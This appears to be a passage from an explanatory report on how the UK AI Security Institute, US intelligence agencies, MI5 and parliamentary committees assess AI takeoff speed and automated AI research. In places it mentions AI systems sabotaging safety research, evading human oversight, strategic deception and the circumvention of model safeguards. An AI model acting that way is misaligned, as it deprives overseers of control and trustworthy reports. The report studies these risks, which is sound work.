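R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers at AISI and several universities tested this part of the work more directly. The team gave agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and six days to produce papers of their own. The agents read the literature, set up the computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The researchers who wrote the original papers then assessed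 the agents' papers as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main weakness was judgement. They kept pursuing unpromising ideas and failed to fix many of the problems that their own automated reviews had found. A shortage of money does not explain the failure, because neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget. One declared its project finished seven hours early. The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers had worked on the same questions themselves. Still, the experiment is better evidence about open-ended research than cyber tasks are, and it suggests that agents can improve quickly at cyber tasks while remaining poor at open-ended research.

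The last step, from automated research to a takeoff, depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. AISI's cyber tests provide no evidence on this, because a doubling time of 4.7 months is consistent with a strong feedback loop, a weak one or none.

#### Models and data that outsiders do not see

These measurements cover only models that AISI can test. It sometimes gets access before a model's public release, but only if the company agrees. In 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The trend AISI measures may therefore lag behind the systems companies use for their own research.

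Even with better access to models, institutes would need data about the companies themselves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking how researchers spend their time, what share of research spending goes to capital instead of labour, and how often AI systems subvert the work. An institute cannot learn these things by testing a model. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that no frontier company systematically reports how much of its research is automated, how much computing power goes to experiments directed by AI, or how much AI-generated ideas have improved its models. They therefore considered it unclear how much AI was accelerating research.

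### The US centre and other institutes

Among the national institutes, AISI has the most substantial public record on research automation. Besides the interviews, the chart and the NeurIPS experiment, AISI published tests in April 2026 of whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research. In October it published a study of whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited information. Rebuilding these tools is fairly close to AI research, although AISI wanted to know whether restricting access to them would keep them from people who might misuse them. Its directors also discussed research automation in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

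The US government's centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has worked closely with AISI. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. The American centre, then called US AISI, used a set of tasks called Cybench in its cyber tests of o1 (US AISI, 2024). In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability.

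Tests of individual models show who is ahead at a given moment, but measuring a trend requires running the same tests on many models over several years. Comparisons between models are more useful for judging how quickly abilities spread. In another 2026 study, AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. If skill at AI research spread as quickly, a company that automated its research first would have only a short lead, unless it kept its best models to itself.

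Other national institutes have contributed mostly by working together on testing methods. An international exercise on AI agents in July 2025 covered risks such as fraud, cyber attacks and leaks of sensitive information. A year later, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul to continue work on common standards for evaluation.

The most explicit forecast from anyone connected with the US centre comes from Paul Christiano, who was its head of safety from 2024 to 2026 and remains an adviser. In a series of lectures, he predicted that AI capabilities would improve much faster within a year or two as AI began to automate AI research (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but gave the lectures in a personal capacity.

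## The UK AI Security Institute's letter of November 2026

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026 about the prospect of AI that builds its own successors. The government published their four-page letter the next day, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. AISI published a technical primer with the letter. A year earlier, AISI had warned readers not to treat its Frontier AI Trends Report as a forecast. The letter did make a judgement about the future, though the directors called themselves "highly uncertain" about it. They believed that if AI development stayed on its current course, oversight and control could fall behind what the systems can do, and that this could cause significant harm.

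This is weaker than a forecast of a fast takeoff, since capabilities could outpace oversight even at a steady rate of progress if oversight improved more slowly. But the directors also connected their worry to takeoff. The Straits Times quoted them as writing that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", because companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. The phrase doesn't include a date, and recursive self-improvement could still be far away.

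### What the companies report about their own research

Inc. Russia reported that AISI drew on three years of its own research and on data from Anthropic, OpenAI and independent research organisations. In August 2026, Claude did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. AI contributed substantially to more than 90% of the company's research. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed almost 48 hours of agent work every day, up from about four hours at the start of the year. Each company produced its own figures, and none of the figures measures how much faster AI is improving.

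Anthropic's 26% is easy to misread because it depends on a threshold. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt". The share of tasks Claude leads can therefore rise quickly without an equally large change in how much it contributes. If Claude went from doing 45% of a typical task to 55%, the task would start to count, although Claude's contribution had grown by less than a quarter. The tasks it leads may also be the more routine ones.

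OpenAI's figure rose about twelvefold within the year, but it measures the quantity of work, not its value. If the agents' work were as useful as the researchers' own, each researcher would be doing the work of about seven people. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The companies differ, but the gap suggests that much of the agents' work adds little, or that something else is slowing the research.

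Computing power is one candidate. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, running its agents in September would have cost about twice as much as its researchers' pay, excluding shares. The company's real costs are presumably lower, but automated research clearly already uses a lot of computing power.

Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model. In October, Sarma and colleagues had similarly found that no disclosed system anywhere in the industry set its own research agenda or designed its own successors.

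### Why progress could speed up in 2027, and why it might not

AISI warned that using AI to build AI could substantially speed up progress as early as 2027. It also warned that if AI systems came to design more capable successors by themselves, changes that used to take years could take far less time. The first claim requires only more of the automation already happening, whereas the second requires a development loop that runs without people. Inc. Russia attached the date to the first claim, so it would be a mistake to quote AISI as predicting recursive self-improvement in 2027.

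Some evidence from inside the industry supports the first claim. Earlier in November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, according to *Iron Makes Iron*. The statement is hard to weigh because companies have legal reasons to disclose risks early in such filings and commercial reasons to appear more advanced than their rivals.

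AISI acknowledged that it did not know when AI progress would accelerate or by how much. It named three things that could slow progress down:

- a shortage of computing power
- a shortage of new training data
- the inability of AI systems to interpret ambiguous results on their own

The last of these would make the first one worse. If an experiment improves a model's score on one test and lowers it on another, somebody has to decide whether the idea deserves a larger and more expensive trial. An agent that judges badly will waste scarce computing power on ideas that a good researcher would have dropped, as the agents in AISI's NeurIPS experiment tended to do, and adding more agents would multiply that waste.

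Independent scientists had disagreed about the same evidence before the letter came out. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told CityNews in September that developers had for years used models to help build the next generation. He thought attempts to have AI train new AI had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the non-profit Future of Life Institute, took Anthropic's figures to mean that research was getting closer and closer to full autonomy. He said this was probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

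Peter Bentley of University College London was more dismissive than Thickstun. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, published in October, he called the idea of AI generating better and better AI by itself "nonsense", because a system would also have to improve its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. That is a good objection to a loop with no people in it, but it is weaker against AISI's claim about 2027, because people can keep supplying the chips and running the tests while AI speeds up the rest.

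### Why AISI worried even about partial automation

If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to leave some of the checking to other AI systems. Errors those systems miss could then affect the next generation of models. OpenAI's workload figure shows how soon this could become a problem. A researcher who directs 48 hours of agent work a day would need a full eight-hour day to check it, even if checking took only a sixth as long as the work itself. Automatic tests can catch many faults in code, so researchers need not read every line. But these tests are much less useful for judging whether an experiment was well designed or whether its result means what the agent claims.

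This is the most convincing part of AISI's argument, because it would hold even if the feedback loop stayed below its threshold and AI progress never accelerated. Sarma and colleagues describe a related danger. Research agents have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence future systems.

According to Inc. Russia, AISI also warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Governments and independent researchers could therefore find out late what AI can do.

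In an earlier letter, published in September, AISI disclosed that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had also reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. By October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Even when AISI receives a model before its release, the company may already have used it for months in its own research.

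The directors wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They also knew of no method that would ensure that models always act as their developers intend, according to Head Topics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a summary of a report by the German broadcaster n-tv. This lack of evidence does not show that the techniques will fail, but it is a reasonable basis for concern because companies are building the more capable systems anyway.

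### Which parts AISI measured itself

AISI has good evidence on the weaknesses of current safeguards, but very little on whether AI progress will accelerate.

| Claim | Evidence for it | AISI's own measurements |
|---|---|---|
| AI does a growing share of AI research | Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI | Indirect: rapid gains on software and cyber tasks |
| This could speed up progress in 2027 | Inference from those figures and from recent trends | Its cyber tests cannot show how strong the feedback loop is |
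| People will struggle to check the work | Reasoning from the volume of AI output | Tests of models cannot show how companies review their work |
| Internal use hides capabilities | AISI's dealings with the companies | It cannot test models it does not receive |
| Safety techniques may be inadequate | Tests of current systems | Direct for current systems, but extrapolated to stronger ones |

Even the tests of safeguards only partly fit the claim they support. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in December 2025 that people could get round the safety rules of every system AISI had tested. It also reported progress, with the time needed to find a general way round the rules rising from minutes to several hours between model generations. These tests measure how well a model resists people who want to misuse it. That is weak evidence about whether a model will act against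 its developers' intentions, which the directors were also worried about.

### Burnham's use of the letter

Burnham read the main conclusion to the Liaison Committee, including its hedge, and said that he did not wish to be alarmist. But he also used stronger words of his own, telling MPs "We're at the tipping point", according to the Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. In its press release about the session, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street wrote only that the world was "approaching" that point, which it described as the moment when AI can improve itself without human direction, in ways that people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling.

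Burnham had other sources besides the letter. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date, and his office attributed his view to conversations with both AISI and the heads of the companies. His tone had changed since September, when LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reported him telling MPs that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep the country safer.

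The UK takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at a summit that November. He proposed four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
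- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham conceded that the world could not wait until the summit. AISI therefore planned to publish voluntary draft standards within weeks, before a G20 meeting in Miami. They would cover monitoring frontier models, transparency about automated research, and risk management. The transparency standard could be the most useful for judging takeoff speed, because companies that followed it might supply the systematic data on research automation that Sarma and colleagues found missing. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

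At the same session he discussed a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he believed AI tools had enabled. He said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Those attacks are a serious problem, but they involve people misusing existing models and have little bearing on whether AI can build its successors.

### How press accounts changed the wording

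Many readers learned of the letter from reports that made its conclusion sound more certain or the danger sound nearer. The Associated Press changed the directors' "highly uncertain" to "not certain", and 10 Downing Street omitted "highly uncertain" from its press release. In *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, CNA kept the word "prospect" in the article but wrote in the summary above it that self-improving AI itself had "come a lot closer".

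bdnews24 (2026), under the same headline, put a reworded version of the conclusion in quotation marks: "Capabilities may advance faster than our ability to oversee and control them." It left out the uncertainty and attributed AISI's argument to Burnham.

The most misleading word in the coverage was "soon". ITPro wrote in its headline that AI "could soon operate without human control", and Head Topics reported that AI building its own successors could soon be a reality. AISI's claim that the prospect had come closer does not imply that it is near, as "soon" does.

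### Reactions from governments and industry

Burnham's plan depends heavily on the United States, which belongs to the G20 and is home to most of the leading companies. President Trump had already rejected international guardrails in September, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, WSOC-TV reported. On the day of the committee session, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety.

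Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the software company Datactic, thought the government should go further. He told ITPro that companies were unlikely to be transparent voluntarily, and that the UK should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

The principle that people must stay in control is less controversial than the plan. *Iron Makes Iron*, published shortly before the letter, supports laws to enforce it, but warns that fear of recursive self-improvement could lead governments to treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous. The essay also says people should be in control "not just in name but in actual fact". AISI's concern about checking complicates that position, because a researcher who directs six days of agent work every day may be in charge of it without knowing what most of it contains.

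## Intelligence and national security assessments

AISI's letter relied heavily on what AI companies report about themselves. Intelligence agencies can also draw on secret sources, but their published assessments contain much less about takeoff speed. US agencies have written mainly about what China and other rivals might do with AI. In 2026 they also stressed that people must keep control of AI, but their section on it does not estimate how fast it will advance. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spoke more directly about loss of control in October 2025, but he was not discussing speed either.

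### The US Annual Threat Assessment

Every year the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sends Congress an unclassified survey of threats to the country. The Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021 requires it. The National Intelligence Council, ODNI's group of senior analysts, prepares the survey with all the agencies, so it represents their joint official view.

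In 2024 ODNI described AI as "moving into its industrial age", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). ODNI expected both economic benefits and disruption, and said AI could help develop chemical weapons, or new materials that would strengthen the Chinese or Russian military. It also judged that governments were likely to use generative AI to repress people beyond their borders. At the accompanying hearing, officials talked mostly about propaganda and election interference.

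ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) discusses AI under the countries that use it rather than in a section of its own. According to the assessment, China was pursuing AI for surveillance, healthcare, scientific research and weapons, and its companies already led the world in voice and image recognition. Defense One reported that Russia drew attention mainly for its use of AI on the battlefield, especially against drones.

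A year later, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) gave AI its own section, about one page in a document of more than 30. ODNI called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and wrote that it had already influenced the choice of targets in recent conflicts. It added that AI could help design weapons, shape cyber operations and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. ODNI described China as the most capable competitor and wrote that it aimed to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030.

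In the section, ODNI wrote that generative AI had sparked global interest "that shows no signs of slowing". This phrase describes interest in the technology, but is easy to mistake for a forecast about AI progress. ODNI did not predict whether the technology would speed up, continue at the same pace or stall.

### Judgements about rivals and judgements about AI

Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, presented the 2026 assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March. Her prepared remarks, in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), are slightly stronger than the assessment. She told senators that AI capabilities were "rapidly advancing" and that AI would probably accelerate cyber threats. The table lists these statements alongside others from the three assessments.

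| Statement | Year | What it is about | Term for likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments will use generative AI and other intrusive technologies to repress people abroad | 2024 | Governments' use of AI | "Likely" |
| China has a national strategy to displace the US as the most influential AI power by 2030 | 2025 | A rival's plans | "Almost certainly" |
| China's military plans to use language models for deception and fake news | 2025 | A rival's plans | "Probably" |
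| AI will accelerate cyber threats | 2026 (Gabbard) | AI's effect on another threat | "Likely" |
| AI capabilities are advancing rapidly | 2026 (Gabbard) | AI's current pace | None |
| People must keep control of the machines | 2026 | Human control | None |

The likelihood terms all apply to what people will do with AI or what they are planning. Gabbard's remark about rapid progress describes the present, and the call for human control is advice, so neither is a forecast.

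In the strongest of these judgements, ODNI said in 2025 that China "almost certainly" has a strategy to lead the world in AI. The phrase is the highest term on the US likelihood scale, but here it applies to the strategy's existence, not its chance of success.

The AI section of the 2026 assessment comes closest to concerns about AI takeoff in its passages on human control. ODNI wrote that military and intelligence uses of AI carry risks, and that careful engineering should reduce the risk of "AI autonomy" before such systems are widely deployed. Gabbard went further and spoke of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people".

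Her phrase is vague enough to cover dangers as different as a drone that picks the wrong target and an AI system that hides from its developers. Neither requires AI to improve itself or to progress faster than it already does. Her one concrete example of an AI-related attack was an August 2025 operation in which human criminals or spies used an AI tool to extort governments, hospitals and religious institutions. Defense One described the operation as run from China, although in the prepared remarks she does not say who was behind it.

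### How takeoff speed affects the competition with China

The 2026 assessment treats AI mostly as a race between countries, in which American leadership brings a "first-mover advantage". The size of that advantage depends heavily on takeoff speed. If AI capability doubles every year, a country with a six-month lead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If automated research cut the doubling time to three months, the same lead would make them four times as capable.

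This assumes that the second country cannot copy the first. In 2025 ODNI wrote that China was speeding up its technological progress partly through theft, hacking and the recruitment of foreign talent, and that it had stolen hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property. If China could steal the leading models or the methods behind them, a fast takeoff in the United States might bring only a brief lead.

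Access to chips could matter as much as theft. ODNI reported that China could make advanced 7-nanometre chips for phones and cryptocurrency mining, but would struggle to make high-quality ones in large numbers without better manufacturing equipment. If automated research needs enormous computing power, this shortage would limit how many automated researchers China could run, though it would matter less if better algorithms can make up for it.

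The chip judgement may therefore be the most useful one in the assessments for anyone studying takeoff, although ODNI did not present it that way. It also means that any prediction about who will lead in 2030 rests on unstated assumptions about how quickly AI will improve and how much of that improvement will depend on computing power.

### Why the public assessments say so little

The assessment concentrates on the most direct and serious threats, mainly over the following year. A takeoff that analysts expected in 2029 would normally fall outside that period. But ODNI also includes longer-term dangers where early attention could help, and it looks much further ahead on some subjects. In 2026, it projected that the number of missiles threatening the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

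On the page after its discussion of AI, ODNI listed the technical obstacles to quantum computing, such as the difficulty of building larger machines, and concluded that the timing was unclear. It could have written a similar paragraph about AI, with computing power and data as the obstacles, so the one-year focus is only part of the explanation.

A better explanation is the kind of evidence that intelligence agencies collect. The missile projection is about foreign governments' weapons programmes, which the agencies exist to watch. Most of the important evidence about research automation is inside American companies, and US law restricts what intelligence agencies may collect about Americans and American firms. The agencies are therefore better placed to judge whether a Chinese laboratory is catching up than whether AI is accelerating research at an American one.

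One part of the subject clearly belongs to intelligence analysts' normal work. A foreign spy service that compromised an AI company's research agents, as Sarma and colleagues feared an attacker might, would be a familiar kind of threat in a new form, and analysts could study it without assuming anything about takeoff speed.

In both the 2025 and 2026 assessments, the National Intelligence Council offers policymakers more information in a classified setting. Readers of the public text therefore cannot tell whether the agencies have studied recursive self-improvement in secret, or what they concluded if they did.

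The assessment's subjects follow the administration's priorities. Gabbard told the Senate that the assessment was "following the structure of priorities laid out in the National Security Strategy", which the president issues. Defense One found almost nothing in the 2026 assessment or its hearing about AI in disinformation and election interference, which had been prominent two years earlier. It reported that AI-generated disinformation had spread in the meantime, while the Trump administration dismantled efforts to counter it. A subject can evidently disappear from the assessment even if the threat hasn't diminished, so the omission of takeoff is weak evidence that the agencies consider it unlikely.

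The 2026 assessment is cautious about other subjects besides AI. The National Interest (2026) praised it as sharper than the administration's recent strategy documents but complained that it hedged on the most pressing threats, such as current cyber operations, the most likely form of a crisis over Taiwan, and the situation in Europe. OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* called this sort of criticism "almost an annual ritual". If ODNI is guarded in public about Taiwan, which its agencies have watched for decades, it is unlikely to be more open about an intelligence explosion.

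Some in Congress wanted the agencies to pay more attention to the subject. An amendment proposed in June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have officials describe the AI capabilities most important for national security, partly to guide what the intelligence agencies collect. These include model autonomy, strategic deception and the ability to do advanced research that produces "increasingly powerful artificial intelligence". The officials would also run classified and unclassified wargames and other scenario exercises. The proposal still presents AI as a competition between countries, but it treats AI that builds better AI as a subject for intelligence work in its own right.

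### MI5's warning about autonomous AI

On 16 October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, used his annual speech on threats to Britain to raise the possibility that AI could escape human control. Most of his remarks on AI, however, concerned how people use it. According to Insurance Journal (2025), he said that terrorists used AI for propaganda and to scout targets, while hostile states used it to manipulate elections and improve their cyber attacks. MI5 also used it to make its own work more effective.

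McCallum then turned to "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control", which he called a potential future risk. Here the possible danger was the AI system itself, with no terrorist or foreign government directing it. He described this problem more clearly than ODNI did in the AI section it published five months later.

The Independent quoted him as saying that he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", but that it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm. It also reported that British spies had already begun to work on the risk.

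The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the upper house, cited the speech in a discussion of loss of control. It wrote that experts had identified theoretical ways this could happen, but that the likelihood and impact were uncertain. McCallum's "may" does not correspond to any step on the UK's probability yardstick either. He argued that a security service should prepare for a serious danger before it knows how likely it is. This is reasonable, but it does not indicate how much time there is to prepare.

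The speech is also compatible with any takeoff speed. Even if progress were slow, an AI system could evade its overseers if they gave it too much access and monitored it poorly. Faster progress would make this more dangerous because the overseers would have less time to find and correct their mistakes.

### The 2024 memorandum and RAND's research

President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, issued in October 2024, a year before McCallum's speech, treated AI that builds better AI as a key concern, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. The memorandum directs government agencies' work and does not show how likely officials thought this was or when they expected it. The AI section of ODNI's 2026 assessment does not mention AI that develops AI.

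The same month, RAND, a non-profit research organisation known for its work on defence, explained how such a feedback loop might begin. RAND's *How AI Can Automate AI Research and Development* (2024) observes that AI progress comes mostly from experiments rather than theory, so companies have to build many prototypes to test their ideas. Much of this work suits AI agents because it is easy to specify and the results are easy to measure. More reliable agents could later propose hypotheses and analyse results as well, and each generation of AI would then help companies reach the next one sooner.

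RAND judged the effects of research automation in 2024 to be minor. AI was generating half of the code at Google, and Amazon claimed to have saved 4,500 years of developers' work, but agents still needed a lot of human guidance on problems with many steps. RAND also expected outsiders to find research automation hard to track, because companies would guard what they knew. It warned that the companies themselves could lose insight into how their systems worked if they delegated too much of the research to AI.

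Sarma and colleagues returned to the subject for RAND in October 2026. RAND funded the study itself, and no government department commissioned it, so it is not an official assessment. By then, several frontier companies reported that AI was generating most of their new code. The study found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda, but companies might have undisclosed systems that do.

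The study includes a taxonomy of activities related to recursive self-improvement, which it defines loosely as AI systems contributing to their own improvement. It treats this as something that has not yet begun, although a model that writes most of the code for its successor is arguably already doing it.

RAND's expectation that research automation would be hard to track has held up well, since two years later the companies still did not report the data systematically. Because Sarma and colleagues did not know how quickly AI was accelerating research, they looked for policies that would work well across a range of possible trajectories. This is a sensible way to plan, but it does not help a government decide how urgently to act.

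The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends getting the missing information directly from the companies. It wants them to publish data on trends and risks in automated research, and Congress to require transparency about how they manage those risks. It also proposes legal protection for whistleblowers and an annual budget of at least $84 million for the US government's AI testing centre, more than eight times the centre's reported 2026 funding. The centre would advise senior officials directly, so they could learn about research automation at American companies without depending on agencies whose main job is to watch foreign companies.

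## Hearings and committee reports in Congress and the UK Parliament

Legislators have a practical reason to care how fast AI improves, because laws take a long time to write. A House of Lords committee pointed out in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) that Britain did not make drivers wear seat belts until 1983, 98 years after their invention. A lawyer told the committee that the EU had started work on its AI legislation in 2019 and that the rules would not take effect until about 2025. By comparison, METR's time horizon for leading AI systems grew 180-fold in the two years to February 2026.

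Committee reports quote witnesses, written submissions and the press before stating any conclusions. The most dramatic statements about speed usually come from the people quoted. The committees have been more guarded, and most of their conclusions concern how much attention a danger deserves, not how soon it might arrive. The main exception is the Lords committee, which in February 2024 described how likely existential risk was within stated periods. It defined existential risk as a global threat to human life.

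### The Commons science committee, 2023 and 2024

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published an interim report on AI, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), on 31 August 2023 and a final report in May 2024. The inquiry had begun in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

In its interim report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (2023) listed twelve challenges of governing AI, including bias and copyright. It called the last one "the existential challenge" and wrote that some people think AI is a major threat to human life, and that if that is possible, governance has to protect national security.

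The committee then quoted people on both sides. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's AI taskforce, had written that "God-like AI" could make humanity obsolete or destroy it, though he found it hard to predict when it would emerge. Matt Clifford, a government adviser, said that the models he expected in two years could pose threats that would kill "many humans, not all humans". On the other side, Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, said that talk of AGI left no room for rational discussion of other outcomes.

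The committee took these three statements from newspapers, an interview and a newsletter, not from evidence given to the inquiry. The two-year period Clifford gave ended in June 2025 without any such disaster, but he was talking about what models would make possible, so this does not settle whether he was right.

Two of the people quoted had given evidence to the committee on 25 January 2023: Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, and his co-researcher Michael Cohen (Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Osborne believed that predictions of existential risk could come true, and suggested the international framework for nuclear weapons as a model for reducing the risk. In its report, the committee placed his view directly after a mention of the public warning that researchers and developers issued in May 2023, as if he were responding to it, although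 he had spoken four months earlier.

On races between countries, Cohen asked the committee to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would in fact kill everyone. If all countries understood what it did, he said, "there is no space race for it". The committee noted that reaching this shared understanding, and setting up inspections like those for nuclear weapons, would be a major diplomatic and technical challenge.

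The committee concluded only that the government should address all twelve challenges. It did not side with any of the people it quoted, give a probability, or say how quickly AI might improve. It did not mention AI that improves AI in its section on the existential challenge. The only estimate of likelihood in that section comes from the government's March 2023 white paper, which called the existential risks of AGI "high impact but low probability".

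#### The final report

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had heard 33 witnesses by May 2024. In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), it concluded that existential risk might not be an immediate concern but that governments should not ignore it, even though policy should focus mainly on "the here and now". This is a judgement about priorities, and the committee did not say how many years "immediate" covers. Someone who expects a takeoff in five years could therefore accept it, as could someone who expects one in fifty.

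The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's advice on the opacity of AI has more bearing on takeoff. The committee thought that the workings of some models would remain impossible to explain, so regulators should concentrate on testing and verifying their outputs. That is sensible when an AI system reads medical scans, because doctors can compare its answers with what they later learn about the patients. It is harder when the output is a new training method whose flaws may appear only in the next generation of models. The committee recognised part of this problem, warning that a "human in the loop" might not be able to cope with the power and complexity of a model. AISI's letter of November 2026 took this concern further, because AI that does much of the research may produce more than people can check.

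The committee was also concerned by reports that AISI had struggled to get access to companies' models before release. It wrote its conclusions for whoever won the coming general election. It said the next government should be ready to legislate if regulators' existing powers and developers' voluntary commitments proved insufficient, but did not say what evidence would show this.

### The Lords report of February 2024

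The Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords said at its opening session that it would study how large language models were likely to develop over the next three years, "rather than necessarily focusing on the future", according to the transcript published by UK Parliament. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses, read more than 900 pages of written evidence and had the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge as its specialist adviser.

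#### AI that builds AI

Despite the short horizon, the House of Lords committee wrote that "some automation of model development may occur", by which it meant using AI to build AI. It thought this might significantly speed up some parts of the work and leave fewer people involved. It cited an essay by Tom Davidson on why continuous progress need not be slow.

Just before this, the committee wrote that there was a "realistic possibility" of unexpected, game-changing leaps in AI's ability to solve real problems. On the UK's probability yardstick, that phrase means a chance of nearly one in two. The committee said such leaps were hard to forecast because better inputs do not improve problem-solving predictably, and it cited an online essay about takeoff speeds in support.

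In its discussion of destructive cyber tools, the committee also described a possible future in which AI agents move around the internet semi-autonomously, use payment systems and improve themselves, with "snowball effects". It judged that such systems did not yet exist, though researchers were making progress on the components.

Neither passage led to a conclusion about self-improvement. In the chapter on future trends, the committee formally concluded that language models will have effects comparable to those of the internet, and that the UK should prepare for "technological turbulence". So by early 2024 a parliamentary committee had stated the idea as its own view in a report, but only as background.

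#### The missing warning signs

The committee came closest to a finding about takeoff in its conclusions on catastrophic risk. It used the thresholds in the government's National Risk Register, where a catastrophe means more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or economic damage in the tens of billions of pounds. It considered an AI catastrophe on this scale not likely within three years, but did not rule one out.

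Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told the committee that experts understood the warning indicators for pandemics well but had nothing comparable for the most serious AI risks. The committee agreed, concluding that there were no warning indicators for "a rapid and uncontrollable escalation of capabilities" that would lead to catastrophe. It called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked AISI, as an immediate priority, to publish an assessment of the technical routes to catastrophe and the signs that would precede it.

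Two other witnesses explained why a sudden failure would be hard to fix. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at York, said engineers in civil aviation design software so that they can find faults quickly. After a computer failure disrupted UK flights in 2014, they found the bug within 45 minutes. He did not believe this kind of analysis was yet possible for language models. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, thought developers were wrong to build systems first and try to make them safe afterwards.

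AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, published 22 months after the committee's request, tracks some relevant abilities but is not a forecast. The committee also wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models. It called reliance on a few firms' voluntary commitments "naïve", because the government would be unable to respond if dangerous capabilities emerged suddenly. This is the committee's strongest argument, since it does not depend on how likely a sudden jump is.

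#### How the committee judged existential risk

The committee's main claim was that existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten. It called the chance that they ever would "remote" but above zero.

It reasoned that systems capable of posing such a danger did not yet exist. It also cited researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, who considered current capabilities "meaningfully different" from those that an existential threat would require, and Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, who did not see a strong existential risk from language models. Russell agreed that language models were not on the direct path to superintelligence, but he called them a piece of the puzzle. He said they could not make and carry out long-term plans, but he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than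 20 years to fix such shortcomings.

The committee also cited survey estimates of a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. Its source, the government's discussion paper, gave the figure as more than 10%.

The committee's three-year judgement was well founded, because nobody it quoted on existential risk described how the missing abilities could appear and cause a global disaster by 2027. The evidence for the ten-year judgement was thinner, and Russell's testimony was evidence against it.

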